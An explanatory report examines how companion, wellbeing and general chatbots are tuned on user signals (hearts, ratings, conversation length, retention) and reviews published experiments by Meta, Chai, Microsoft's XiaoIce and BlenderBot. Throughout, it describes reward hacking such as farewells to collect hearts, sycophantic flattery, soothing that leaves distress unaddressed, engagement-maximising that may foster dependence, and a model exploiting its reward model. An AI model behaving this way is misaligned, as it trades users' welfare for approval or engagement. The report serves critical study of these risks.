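# Companion and wellbeing chatbots tuned to users' mood and satisfaction

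## Companion and wellbeing chatbots and the user signals they are tuned on

Companies offer companion chatbots as friends, partners or characters for ongoing personal conversation. Wellbeing chatbots aim to improve mood or mental health, often through exercises taken from therapy. Many people also discuss their problems with general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose main uses are writing, coding and looking things up. The developers of all these products can record user signals, which are actions or statements by users that developers treat as signs of satisfaction, such as a rating, an emoji reaction, another message or a return visit. Some developers then use these signals to train the chatbot, filter its replies or decide which version to release.

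Signs of satisfaction are used as a proxy for the user's welfare, meaning how well their life goes over time, which is harder to observe. Satisfaction and welfare often go together because people tend to like conversations that help them. But a reply may please someone tonight without addressing the cause of their distress. Critics suspect that tuning on user signals has led publicly available chatbots to soothe, flatter or retain users instead of helping with their problems. Whether this has happened, and how far the signals caused it, are empirical questions.

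### The products and their users

All these systems descend from ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum introduced in 1966 with a script that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA followed fixed rules and did not learn from its users. Today's companions run on large language models, which generate a new reply each time, and developers can retrain them on millions of recorded user reactions.

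Companion chatbots differ from general assistants in their relationship with the user. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts a general assistant, whose session ends once it has answered a question, with a companion that keeps up one character over many sessions. Replika, which Luka released in 2017, offers a "friend" for free and a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor to subscribers. On Character.AI and Chai, users write characters and publish them for others to talk to.

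Usage figures are reported in different units and are hard to compare. Replika passed 40 million users in 2025, a total that does not separate active from lapsed users. Character.AI has more than 21 million accounts in the United States, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Chai had more than 1.4 million daily users by early 2025, according to the title of Latent Space's interview with its founder, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. In a July 2026 press release, the company reported millions of daily users (CHAI, 2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that some companion apps have tens of millions of active users in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review advised by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

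Despite its popularity, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). On 2 December the company named a buyer that plans to keep the platform running, but the sale still needs court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

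Most people do not use companion chatbots as treatment. In a survey of 404 regular users that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity about the technology, followed by passing time, reducing stress and seeking companionship. Users' reasons affect how well time spent chatting measures whether they got what they wanted. If someone wants entertainment, an hour of chatting is decent evidence that they got it. It is much weaker evidence of success if the same person wants to stop feeling desperate.

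Wellbeing chatbots have a more specific purpose than companion chatbots. Woebot, which Alison Darcy created in 2017, led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to notice and test the thoughts behind low mood. Wysa is a similar app. Much of the early research on wellbeing chatbots studied rule-based systems, which choose among replies that people wrote in advance. Studies of systems built on language models became more common in 2024. Developers can use signals from users to pick better scripts for a rule-based chatbot, but this tuning cannot make it produce new sentences.

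General assistants have by far the widest reach. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counted one billion monthly users of ChatGPT's app in 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Only some of them ask for emotional support, but even one in a hundred would be ten million people a month. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which people formed relationships with such systems unintentionally, while getting work done.

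### What each signal records and misses

Explicit ratings are the plainest signal. Character.AI lets users give a reply one to four stars, and other products offer a thumbs-up or a row of emoji. A rating captures how a reply struck someone just after they read it, so it can miss later effects. If a chatbot suggests that a man see his doctor about his drinking, he might give the reply one star but make the appointment a few days later, and the log would record only the rating. Ratings also leave out users who never give them, and those users may differ from the ones who do.

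Engagement, or how much and how long people use a product, is measured for every user because using the product generates the data. Developers count messages per session, minutes per session, and how often users reject a reply and ask for another. They also track retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days. Opposite causes can produce the same value on these measures. Someone may stop opening the app because it was useless to them, or because they have found a job and are sleeping better. A user leaving can be the best possible result for a wellbeing chatbot, but a company that depends on advertising or subscriptions will find it hard to treat it as a success.

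A deeper objection to inferring welfare from engagement is that even perfect engagement data would not measure welfare. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) distinguishes a system's effects on behaviour from its effects on the person. Session length measures behaviour. The paper is concerned with harmful changes in what a person feels, wants and notices, which can build up over weeks or months even if no single reply looks wrong.

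An app can measure users' expressed mood by asking them to rate how they feel before and after a chat, or by using software to infer it from what they type. Of the signals, this is the closest to welfare, and an hour of relief is valuable to someone in acute distress. But a user can feel better after a chat and still be worse off over the month. Inferring mood from text adds further errors. Ifländer and colleagues point out that the standard schemes sort emotion into a few basic categories and omit its target, so a label of "anger" may not distinguish anger at an employer from anger at the chatbot. Clinical symptom scales cover a longer period and are a closer measure of welfare, but few people fill one in after an ordinary chat.

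### Where a signal enters the system

A logged signal affects a chatbot only once a developer uses it, which can happen at any or all of four points in building the chatbot.

Developers often start by training a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a reply will score on the chosen signal. They collect many past messages, the reply to each, and a record of whether the desired signal followed. From these the reward model learns to estimate r(x, y), the chance that reply y to message x will earn the signal. Meta, for instance, has trained one on the "love" reactions of its assistant's users. A reward model can score any reply, including one that no user has read. But r is an average over past users, so if most people who sent similar messages disliked frankness, a frank reply will score badly even for someone who would have welcomed it.

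In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, because without it, training tends to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly. The score can also cover a whole conversation. CHAI's *Strategic Round II*, the company's own timeline, gives May 2023 as the date of a model trained to lower the probability that a chat session ends. With such an objective, training credits a reply for what the user does several messages later.

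Best-of-N selection filters a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. For each message, the system generates N candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The user therefore cannot tell when a franker reply scored only slightly lower.

User signals can last influence a chatbot when the company decides which version to launch. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of the product and compares the results, such as how many people in each group come back after a month. This doesn't require scoring individual replies. The versions may differ in tone, memory or underlying model, and the company can launch the one with better results without knowing which difference was responsible. Even a developer that never trains on user signals can therefore end up shaping its chatbot around them over successive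 releases.

These methods share one rule, which is to answer a message x with the reply y that maximises r(x, y), the predicted chance of a good signal from the user. Best-of-N selection applies the rule exactly, but only to the candidates it has drawn. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards it gradually, and an A/B test applies it to whole versions of the system. The rule does not include the user's welfare, which affects the choice only to the extent that users reward what is good for them.

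Other AI systems have this problem too. Bengio and colleagues observe that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. Chatbots for lonely people are unusual in that the score comes from the person the system is supposed to help, often when that person is in no state to judge.

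### A worked example

Suppose a user writes that he lost his job in the spring, can't sleep, and has a few drinks every night to switch off. The chatbot can answer in three ways. It can comfort him by saying that this sounds exhausting and anyone would struggle. It can comfort him and ask what his evenings look like now. Or it can say kindly that the nightly drinking may be making his sleep worse and suggest that he talk to a doctor about it. All the numbers below are invented. "Later benefit" is how much better his life is going after three months, in points, than if the chatbot had not replied.

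| Reply | Chance of a thumbs-up | Chance of another message | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Comfort with a question | 0.78 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Naming the drinking | 0.61 | 0.45 | 5 |

A system tuned on approval selects plain comfort, which has the highest approval score, 0.84. Comfort with a question scores only slightly lower, but the system selects the highest score regardless of the margin. Across a thousand such users, choosing plain comfort over comfort with a question gains 60 thumbs-up and loses 2,000 points of later benefit. A system tuned on further messages selects comfort with a question, because questions invite answers. With these numbers, tuning on engagement helps the user more than tuning on approval, though neither system selects the reply that would help him most.

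The size of the effect depends on how the approval signal is used. Suppose the untuned chatbot would write plain comfort 30 per cent of the time, comfort with a question 40 per cent, and the remark about drinking 30 per cent. If best-of-N selection picks the reply with the highest approval score from four candidates, the user gets plain comfort whenever at least one candidate offers it, which happens 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). He reads about the drinking only if all four candidates mention it, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. With eight candidates, he gets plain comfort 94 per cent of the time.

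Reinforcement learning shifts the model in the same direction, and the penalty for straying from the original model controls how far. In the standard form, training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times a measure of the distance from the original model. Ideally, each reply's new probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. With β at 0.1, the shares of 30, 40 and 30 per cent become about 55, 40 and 5. A smaller β weakens the penalty and pushes the frank reply's share closer to zero.

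The obvious fix is to include the user's welfare in the score. If the developer added 0.05 for each point of later benefit, the reply that offers comfort with a question would score highest. At 0.1 per point, the reply that names the drinking would score highest. But later benefit, shown in the last column of the table, is hard to measure. A thumbs-up arrives in seconds, while the benefit takes three months to appear, depends on many other things, and is logged only if someone follows up with the user.

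The example also assumes that the replies people rate highest are not the ones that help them most, which could be false. If people in trouble gave their best ratings to frank and useful replies, the columns would rank the replies in the same order, and tuning on approval would do no harm. Because the numbers are invented, they illustrate how tuning would teach a chatbot to favor approval over benefit, but they are not evidence that the two differ in practice.

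### Soothing, sycophancy and emotional dependence

People who loosely call chatbots "manipulative" conflate three different things that can go wrong. One is soothing, which means easing the distress a user expresses while leaving its cause unexamined. The comforting reply in the example becomes soothing if the man gets it every night until winter, even though every sentence in it may be true.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. A sycophantic reply would tell the man that he has earned his drinks and that his former manager was a fool. Bengio and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for answers that follow a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. The wider sense suits emotional conversation, where users often want confirmation of judgements about other people that can't be looked up. The best-known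 case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days.

Emotional dependence is a condition of the user, unlike soothing and sycophancy, which are faults in what the chatbot writes. Here, a person depends on a chatbot when they rely on it to regulate their emotions so much that its absence causes distress or their other relationships suffer. Bengio and colleagues use a more clinical definition that includes craving, submission and self-deception. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened attachment. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, so that is about a million people, though heightened attachment is a looser condition than dependence. An honest and useful chatbot could still produce dependence because it is available in the middle of the night, when other people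 are asleep.

Comfort is often the right help. A bereaved person has no problem for a chatbot to solve, and a man who lost his job yesterday may need a night's sleep before he needs advice. Someone whose family and doctor have already talked to him about his drinking may close the app if the chatbot brings it up too, and then the frank reply does him no good. Good friends and good therapists often comfort people, but they also notice when the same trouble keeps coming up. A single reply therefore seldom shows whether a chatbot's comfort is harming the user. Judging that requires looking at its replies over time and at what happens to the user.

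### From signal to harm

The argument against tuning chatbots on user signals depends on three claims: that the tuning changes how the chatbot behaves, that this behaviour changes the user, and that the change is for the worse. Each claim can be true even if the next is false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Flattery in a chatbot's logs can have causes other than a user signal. Language models learn warmth and agreeableness from human writing before any user rates them. The chatbot's persona, which is written by the company or, on some platforms, by users, can also encourage flattery. The raters whom developers pay to judge replies during training may like agreement as much as customers do. Isolating the signal's effect requires comparing two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they were tuned on that signal.

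It is hard to tell from observation whether the behaviour changes users, because people choose how much they chat. Heavy users of companions are lonelier in some studies, but Bengio and colleagues also cite work in which existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use, so the loneliness may have come first. Random assignment addresses that problem, but a month-long experiment cannot detect a harm that takes a year to appear.

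Judging whether a chatbot affects users for the worse requires a measure of welfare and a point of comparison. A chatbot that only soothes may be better for a user than an evening alone but worse than the phone call to a sister that it replaced. The findings so far are mixed. Bengio and colleagues list studies that link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, others in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and one that found no measurable effect on dependence or social health.

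Users' own judgments do not settle whether a chatbot harms them either. Ifländer and colleagues argue that long exposure can reshape a person's emotional responses in ways that feel authentic to that person, and they count harms even when the person does not recognise them. The argument is plausible because people do come to accept diminished lives, but a theory that discounts every satisfied user in advance is very hard to refute. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring outcomes that do not depend on how the user feels about the chatbot, such as symptoms, sleep, work, drinking and time with other people.

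Outside researchers can study users with surveys and experiments, but they can rarely test how the signal affects a deployed product, because the developer holds the logs and the alternative versions of the model. Bengio and colleagues identify limited access to real interaction data as a constraint on independent research.

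## Developers' experiments on their own users

Meta and Chai have both published experiments on live users that compared chatbots tuned on user signals with untuned versions. The results are mostly evidence about whether tuning changes a chatbot's behaviour, which is the first of the three claims in the argument against tuning.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart, and they do so on about 0.1 per cent of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant on those hearts and tested it on the public.

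They chose hearts because hearts were plentiful in total, plainly positive and linked to retention. They checked the link by comparing new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14, allowing for differences such as how many messages each person had sent. When a user's heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, while a higher share of thumbs-down went with lower odds.

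The link between hearts and retention is weaker than it sounds. Odds that are 8 per cent higher turn a 50 per cent chance of staying into about 52 per cent, and 10 percentage points is 100 times the signal's average of 0.1 per cent. People who leave hearts may also be people who already liked the product and would have stayed anyway. A heart may well mark a contented user, but a chatbot that earns more hearts won't necessarily keep more people. Han and colleagues report no retention figures from their live test.

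A million ordinary replies contain only about 1,000 hearts, which gives few positive examples for training a reward model. The authors therefore assembled a million examples in which 100,000 replies had a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest reply and a label for whether a heart followed. When given one reply with a heart and one without, both from later conversations, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85 per cent of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom give them hearts.

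Han and colleagues tested how well the score forecast hearts, using ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly on hearts. They scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tested those versions live. They propose using the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Hearts could then determine which model the public gets even if no model were trained on them.

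For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Training gave a helpfulness score a weight of 0.7 and a safety score a weight of 0.3 in all three. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. During training, the model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Only the weight on hearts differed, so any consistent difference between the versions is very likely due to it. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

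| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent in the moderate version and 28 per cent in the aggressive one. That is 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies, while more than 998,000 replies still got none. The 95 per cent interval for the moderate version runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so it only just excludes zero. The calculation treated every prompt as independent, but Meta had randomised users, and a few who give hearts freely could shift the result. The true interval is therefore probably wider, and the moderate gain may be chance. The aggressive version's interval,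 187 to 374, is much further from zero.

The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' choices between pairs of replies. Han and colleagues report that it fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but differences between scores are meaningful. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to score paired choices, an annotator prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If the published averages are on that scale, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 times in 100. Against the moderate version, they would prefer it about 52 times in 100. These are real losses, though a user might not notice them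 in a single chat.

Users would have noticed the tuned models closing conversations that nobody had asked to close. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often leave one as they sign off, and the models learned the association. When one user greeted the assistant partway through a chat, the tuned model replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version answered several turns of gibberish with one farewell after another. Across a million replies, it would produce about 20,800 more goodbyes than the baseline, along with its 280 extra hearts. The researchers call this reward hacking, and they found the repetitive kind only in the aggressive version.

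Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their replies were about the same length, but more cheerful and with more exclamation marks. Meta was tuning a general assistant, but among its ten most common uses, hearts rose most where people used it as a companion, in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

### The reply to an unhappy user

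Han and colleagues print pairs of replies to show which kinds their reward model scores higher. In one pair, the assistant has asked how the user's day is going, and the user has said that they are unhappy. Both replies express sympathy, ask whether the user would like to talk about what is bothering them, and offer to listen. The baseline's reply then ends by asking, "What's on your mind?" The higher-scoring reply instead ends with an assurance that tough times are temporary and a list of resources for anyone who needs immediate support. The researchers' explanation is that a reply with resources and no follow-up question is more likely to receive a heart.

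The higher-scoring reply leans toward soothing. The assistant promises that things can improve before anyone knows what the problem is or how serious it is, and it ends in a way that invites thanks more than an account of what happened. If the assistant did this every time, a user could receive many kind words without ever describing the problem.

There is also a fair case for deleting the question. The reply still includes an invitation to talk, which the user can accept. The question mostly repeated that invitation, so an editor might have cut it too. For someone in danger, a list of places to get help is more useful than another question from a chatbot. Han and colleagues also found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so the replies people love are often ones that annotators find useful.

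Warmth and usefulness may go together in ordinary replies, because careful answers tend to have both, but this holds less well once training begins. Training selects for replies with unusually high scores, and these can be warm without being useful, as when the assistant answered gibberish by wishing people a fantastic day. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose. The authors attribute this to a fixed amount of training effort, so that more effort on hearts leaves less for everything else. That explanation and the selection for high scores may both be right.

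The drop in follow-up questions was measured across many conversations, which makes it broader evidence than the one conversation chosen for its large difference in score. But the authors counted any question at the end of a reply, and their example is "How can I help you further?" An unhappy user loses nothing if half of those disappear. A better test would take only the conversations in which someone mentions a problem, count how often each version asks about its cause, and look at what the person writes next. Meta has the logs to do this. Its published results clearly show that training on hearts made the assistant warmer and quicker to wrap up, but only a few suggestive examples support the claim that it made the assistant soothe people in trouble.

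### Chai and the length of a conversation

Two years earlier, Chai had tuned its companion chatbots on a very different signal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. A reward model then picked each reply from several candidates, usually four, a method called best-of-N selection.

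Training the reward model required examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to label them would have been slow, so the labels came from users' behaviour instead. One kind of label depended on whether the conversation continued. Another marked a reply as bad if the user asked the chatbot to try again. The third came from star ratings, which the app requested for 5 per cent of replies. The ratings provided little information because 84 per cent of them were the maximum of four stars.

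The continuation label has a setting, K, the number of further messages a user must send for a reply to count as engaging. With K = 2, every reply in a chat gets a 1 except the last two, which get a 0. (The printed formula puts the second-last reply in both groups, but the paper's description in words gives it a 0.) For example, if a woman opens the app on the evening after a break-up and the chatbot sends six replies, the first four get a 1 and the last two get a 0.

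| Reply | What the chatbot writes | Messages she sends afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what has happened | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Says it is sorry about the break-up | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Asks how long they were together | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Agrees that he treated her badly | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Asks which friend she usually turns to | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Suggests calling that friend tonight | 0 | 0 |

She puts the phone down, then picks it up again and calls her friend. Most people would consider the last two replies the best of the evening, but the rule marks them as failures. The labels would have been the same if the sixth reply had been an insult and she had left in disgust. The retry label would have done better here, because she never asked for a different answer and so all six replies would have counted as good.

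Every conversation contributes some replies labelled zero, even if it ends for an unrelated reason such as dinner. One mislabelled chat makes no difference to a reward model trained on millions. But advice to talk to somebody ends a chat when the user takes it, so over many chats such advice will tend to appear near the end, and the reward model will learn to score it low. If three of four candidate replies ask a user another question about her ex-boyfriend and one suggests calling a friend, the filter will tend to discard the suggestion.

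Filtering with a reward model trained on 12 million examples of the continuation label lengthened conversations by 51 per cent relative to the same chatbot without the filter. Training on the same number of examples of the retry label gave a 21 per cent increase. Going from four to sixteen candidates lengthened conversations by about another 14 per cent, but generating the extra candidates costs money and takes time, and one added second of waiting shortened conversations by 3 per cent. Irvine and colleagues settled on four candidates.

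Their abstract gives larger figures, with conversations up by as much as 70 per cent and retention up by more than 30 per cent. The highest gain in length among the experiments they describe is 54 per cent, and that one also involved swapping in a differently trained chatbot. Nor did the big gains in length and retention occur together. In a month-long test on new users, a label that required the chat to continue without a retry raised retention at day 30 by 30 per cent, and conversations in that group were only 17 per cent longer. (The paper also still has a few placeholders where results should be, such as an "X%" for the gain from setting K to 2.)

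In the same month-long test, filtering on continuation alone made conversations 24 per cent longer and raised retention by 12 per cent. Filtering on retries alone made them only 4 per cent longer but raised retention by 25 per cent. Avoiding replies that users disliked therefore seems to have done more for retention at Chai than prolonging conversations, and a companion could lengthen its chats without gaining much loyalty. Retention is still a commercial outcome, though. Users may return because they enjoy the app or because they have come to need it.

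The length measure also leaves out the users most relevant to a study of dependence. On one day in October 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 per cent (roughly 6,400) ran past 500 messages and 0.1 per cent (roughly 530) past 5,000. Such long conversations make the average vary from sample to sample, so Irvine and colleagues averaged only over conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically sensible, but the measure would not register a change that drew more people into conversations of thousands of messages.

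### What Chai has done since

Chai has since moved from filtering replies to training the chatbot itself, as it did with its May 2023 model designed to keep sessions going. It has replaced GPT-J with its own models, trained on user feedback. In 2023 it also opened Chaiverse, a platform where outside developers submit models for users to try. The developers compete for cash prizes that depend on engagement.

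The company's measures have also shifted a little. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes a method for combining several chat models and compares the results by retention and by average time spent per visiting user. A user counts as engaged at a given moment if they interacted shortly before or after it, and the company compares the share of engaged users in the test and control groups. The paper adds the extra measure because retention may not capture what the developers really care about, which is how long users stay captivated.

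### XiaoIce and Replika

The practice predates Chai. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China in 2014. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that they were trying to maximise the expected number of conversation turns per session. The average rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the sixth. In their own study, conversations between people averaged 9 turns.

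Turns per session influenced XiaoIce mainly through A/B tests of new features, because hand-written rules governed much of the system and most of its replies came from a store of past conversations. The rise to 23 turns per session was not an experimental result, since Microsoft added voice calls, new platforms and more than 200 skills over the same years. One test did isolate the effect of a component that changed the subject when a user seemed bored, for example when the answers shrank to "OK" or "I see". Over a month, it added half a turn to the average session. In a published example conversation, a user says he is going to bed, XiaoIce replies that it will dream about its favourite singer, and they go on to discuss a song and concert tickets. This is a mild early example of the messages that auditors have since recorded companion apps sending when users say goodbye.

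Zhou and colleagues saw that developers could game their measure. A chatbot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" prolongs a session, but people soon tire of it. They therefore averaged the measure over one to six months, so that such tricks would lower the score. The longer period does not correct for dependence, however, because someone who cannot stop chatting will score well every month. They warned that users might become addicted to a companion with an impossibly perfect personality, and after finding one text conversation that lasted more than 29 hours, they limited sessions to 30 minutes to force breaks.

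Much less is public about Replika. In *Creating a safe Replika experience*, the company attributes its chatbot's replies largely to "the training data and what the model prioritizes". That description would fit a system trained on users' votes on its replies, but it would also fit many others, so it is not evidence that Replika is trained on votes, let alone of what effect such training has had.

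### The distortion follows the signal

Meta's hearts and Chai's conversation lengths have opposite effects on how a chatbot handles the end of a conversation. People leave a heart as they say goodbye, so a chatbot trained on hearts learns to end conversations warmly. A label based on continuation counts every ending against the chatbot, so the filter favours replies that keep the user typing. The woman in the example would get a cheerful send-off from the first chatbot and a seventh question from the second. Neither developer intended these habits, which follow from what each signal records and are hard to explain as a general tendency of language models to please people.

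This comparison is limited because Han and colleagues examined what their tuned models wrote, while Irvine and colleagues reported how long people stayed and how often they returned, without analysing the text. How Chai's filter held users' attention therefore has to be inferred. The two products also differed in almost everything else, from model size to people's reasons for using them.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), a study at Meta and New York University, removes most of those differences by trying several signals on one chatbot. The researchers used 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. They trained a separate reward model for each signal, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. A language model then checked whether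 the chosen replies were controversial, unfriendly or asking for information. Its answers matched the researchers' own more than 90 per cent of the time.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User replied with 20 words or more | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
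| User's reply was positive | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| User's reply was joyful | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Pang and colleagues found that BlenderBot became more provocative when its replies were chosen for how likely people were to answer them. They suggest that controversial remarks goad users into replying. Choosing replies that people were likely to answer with joy halved the number of controversial ones. Paid judges preferred these joy-tuned replies to the original chatbot's, but they did not prefer the replies tuned only to get an answer. This suggests that another message from a user is not proof of satisfaction.

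The gentler signals have a drawback that matters more for emotional support than for small talk. According to the paper, a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, including the unhappy things that happen in ordinary life. Few people reply joyfully when asked about a bereavement, so a companion tuned on joyful replies might learn to avoid the subject.

One row of the table seems to contradict Meta's result. Tuning on joy increased the share of replies that asked for information, while tuning on hearts halved the follow-up questions, though both signals are positive. Part of the increase did not come from tuning on joy, since choosing the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability also raised the share, to 43 per cent. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to when users can give each signal. Pang and colleagues could detect joy only in a user's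 next message, which had to have at least five words, so a reply that ended the chat could never be counted as bringing joy. Users can give a heart without sending another message.

The tuned versions were tested on stored conversations. Neither real people nor simulated users, which later studies employ, chatted with them, so the results describe single replies rather than long conversations. BlenderBot was also a small model that went off topic fairly often even without tuning. But the comparison tuned the same chatbot on different signals, and its faults varied with the signal.

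### Meta's later social chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the characters that people create and chat with on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim was to increase engagement, both the share of days on which people used the characters and how much they used them. Meta released eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those did better than the version before in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in how widely people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much they used them.

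The team built reward models for several user signals, including thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes, but then decided against training directly on them. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question early on, and to give one when they later got a concrete answer, so the reward model scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid the thanks and good-nights, which led the reward model to score flattery highly. Nie and colleagues liken this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Something very similar happened with hearts in a different product, so it seems less likely that the finding about hearts was specific to that emoji.

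As a remedy, the engineers gave user signals a smaller role. They now use predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation only to help pick examples for an earlier stage of training. The main reward comes from trained annotators, who compare replies and choose the more engaging one. This probably removes some goodbyes and some flattery, but the system is still meant to be engaging, because the annotators judge engagement too.

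On the reward model built from user traffic, the twelfth version's replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, which was unusually often. On a second reward model, built from internal test chats, they did so only 43.7 per cent of the time, and among people who used the characters at all, the amount of use fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues took the gap between the two scores as a warning that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They set a ceiling of 65 per cent on such scores for later versions and now treat a wide gap as a warning sign. The diagnosis was sound, but the scores and usage figures all measured engagement, so the twelfth version would have counted as a success by the same checks if it had flattered people into chatting more and scored well on both reward models.

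The team did track other qualities of the replies. The share with positive sentiment rose from 47 per cent in the first version to 63 per cent in the eighth. The share free of preachiness (moralising or lecturing) rose from 76 per cent in the fourth version to 95 per cent in the eleventh. Few people like being lectured, and most of this is surely an improvement. But a kind remark to a man about his nightly drinking could count as concern or as preaching, depending on who is judging, and a developer that tracks only preaching cannot tell whether concern has disappeared along with it.

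### Measuring welfare in a live test

None of the experiments at Meta, Chai or Microsoft measured users' welfare, for example whether one group slept better, felt less lonely or saw more of their friends than the other. The developers counted hearts, messages, minutes and return visits, and some had people or models judge the replies. The results therefore show that tuning on a signal changes what a chatbot writes and how much people use it, but not whether it leaves users better or worse off.

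Chai's retention test had at least 10,000 users in each group, enough to detect a small difference on a questionnaire even if only one in six answered. A researcher needs about 1,600 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Choosing whom to survey is harder. If tuning makes more people stay, a survey inside the app reaches different kinds of people in the two groups, and it misses everyone who has left, including those who left because they no longer needed a companion. A fair comparison would have to enrol users at the start and follow them up by email a month or more later, whether or not they were still chatting.

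## Simulated training on user approval

Following up with users after a live test reveals harm only after someone has suffered it. A company may accept that risk for a small change of tone, but researchers could not ethically train a therapy chatbot repeatedly on people with addictions to find out how bad its advice becomes. Some researchers instead use language models to play the users and rate the replies. This harms no one and lets the researchers set exactly what earns approval, but the results apply to real products only if some real users rate replies in the same way.

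### Training on simulated patients

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports the central experiment of this kind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further to earn approval from simulated users. In therapy-talk, the setting closest to emotional support, the chatbot answers a patient who feels drawn to something harmful, such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence. In the other three settings, it tries to book tickets with software that always fails, advises people who are unsure about trying something risky, or answers political questions.

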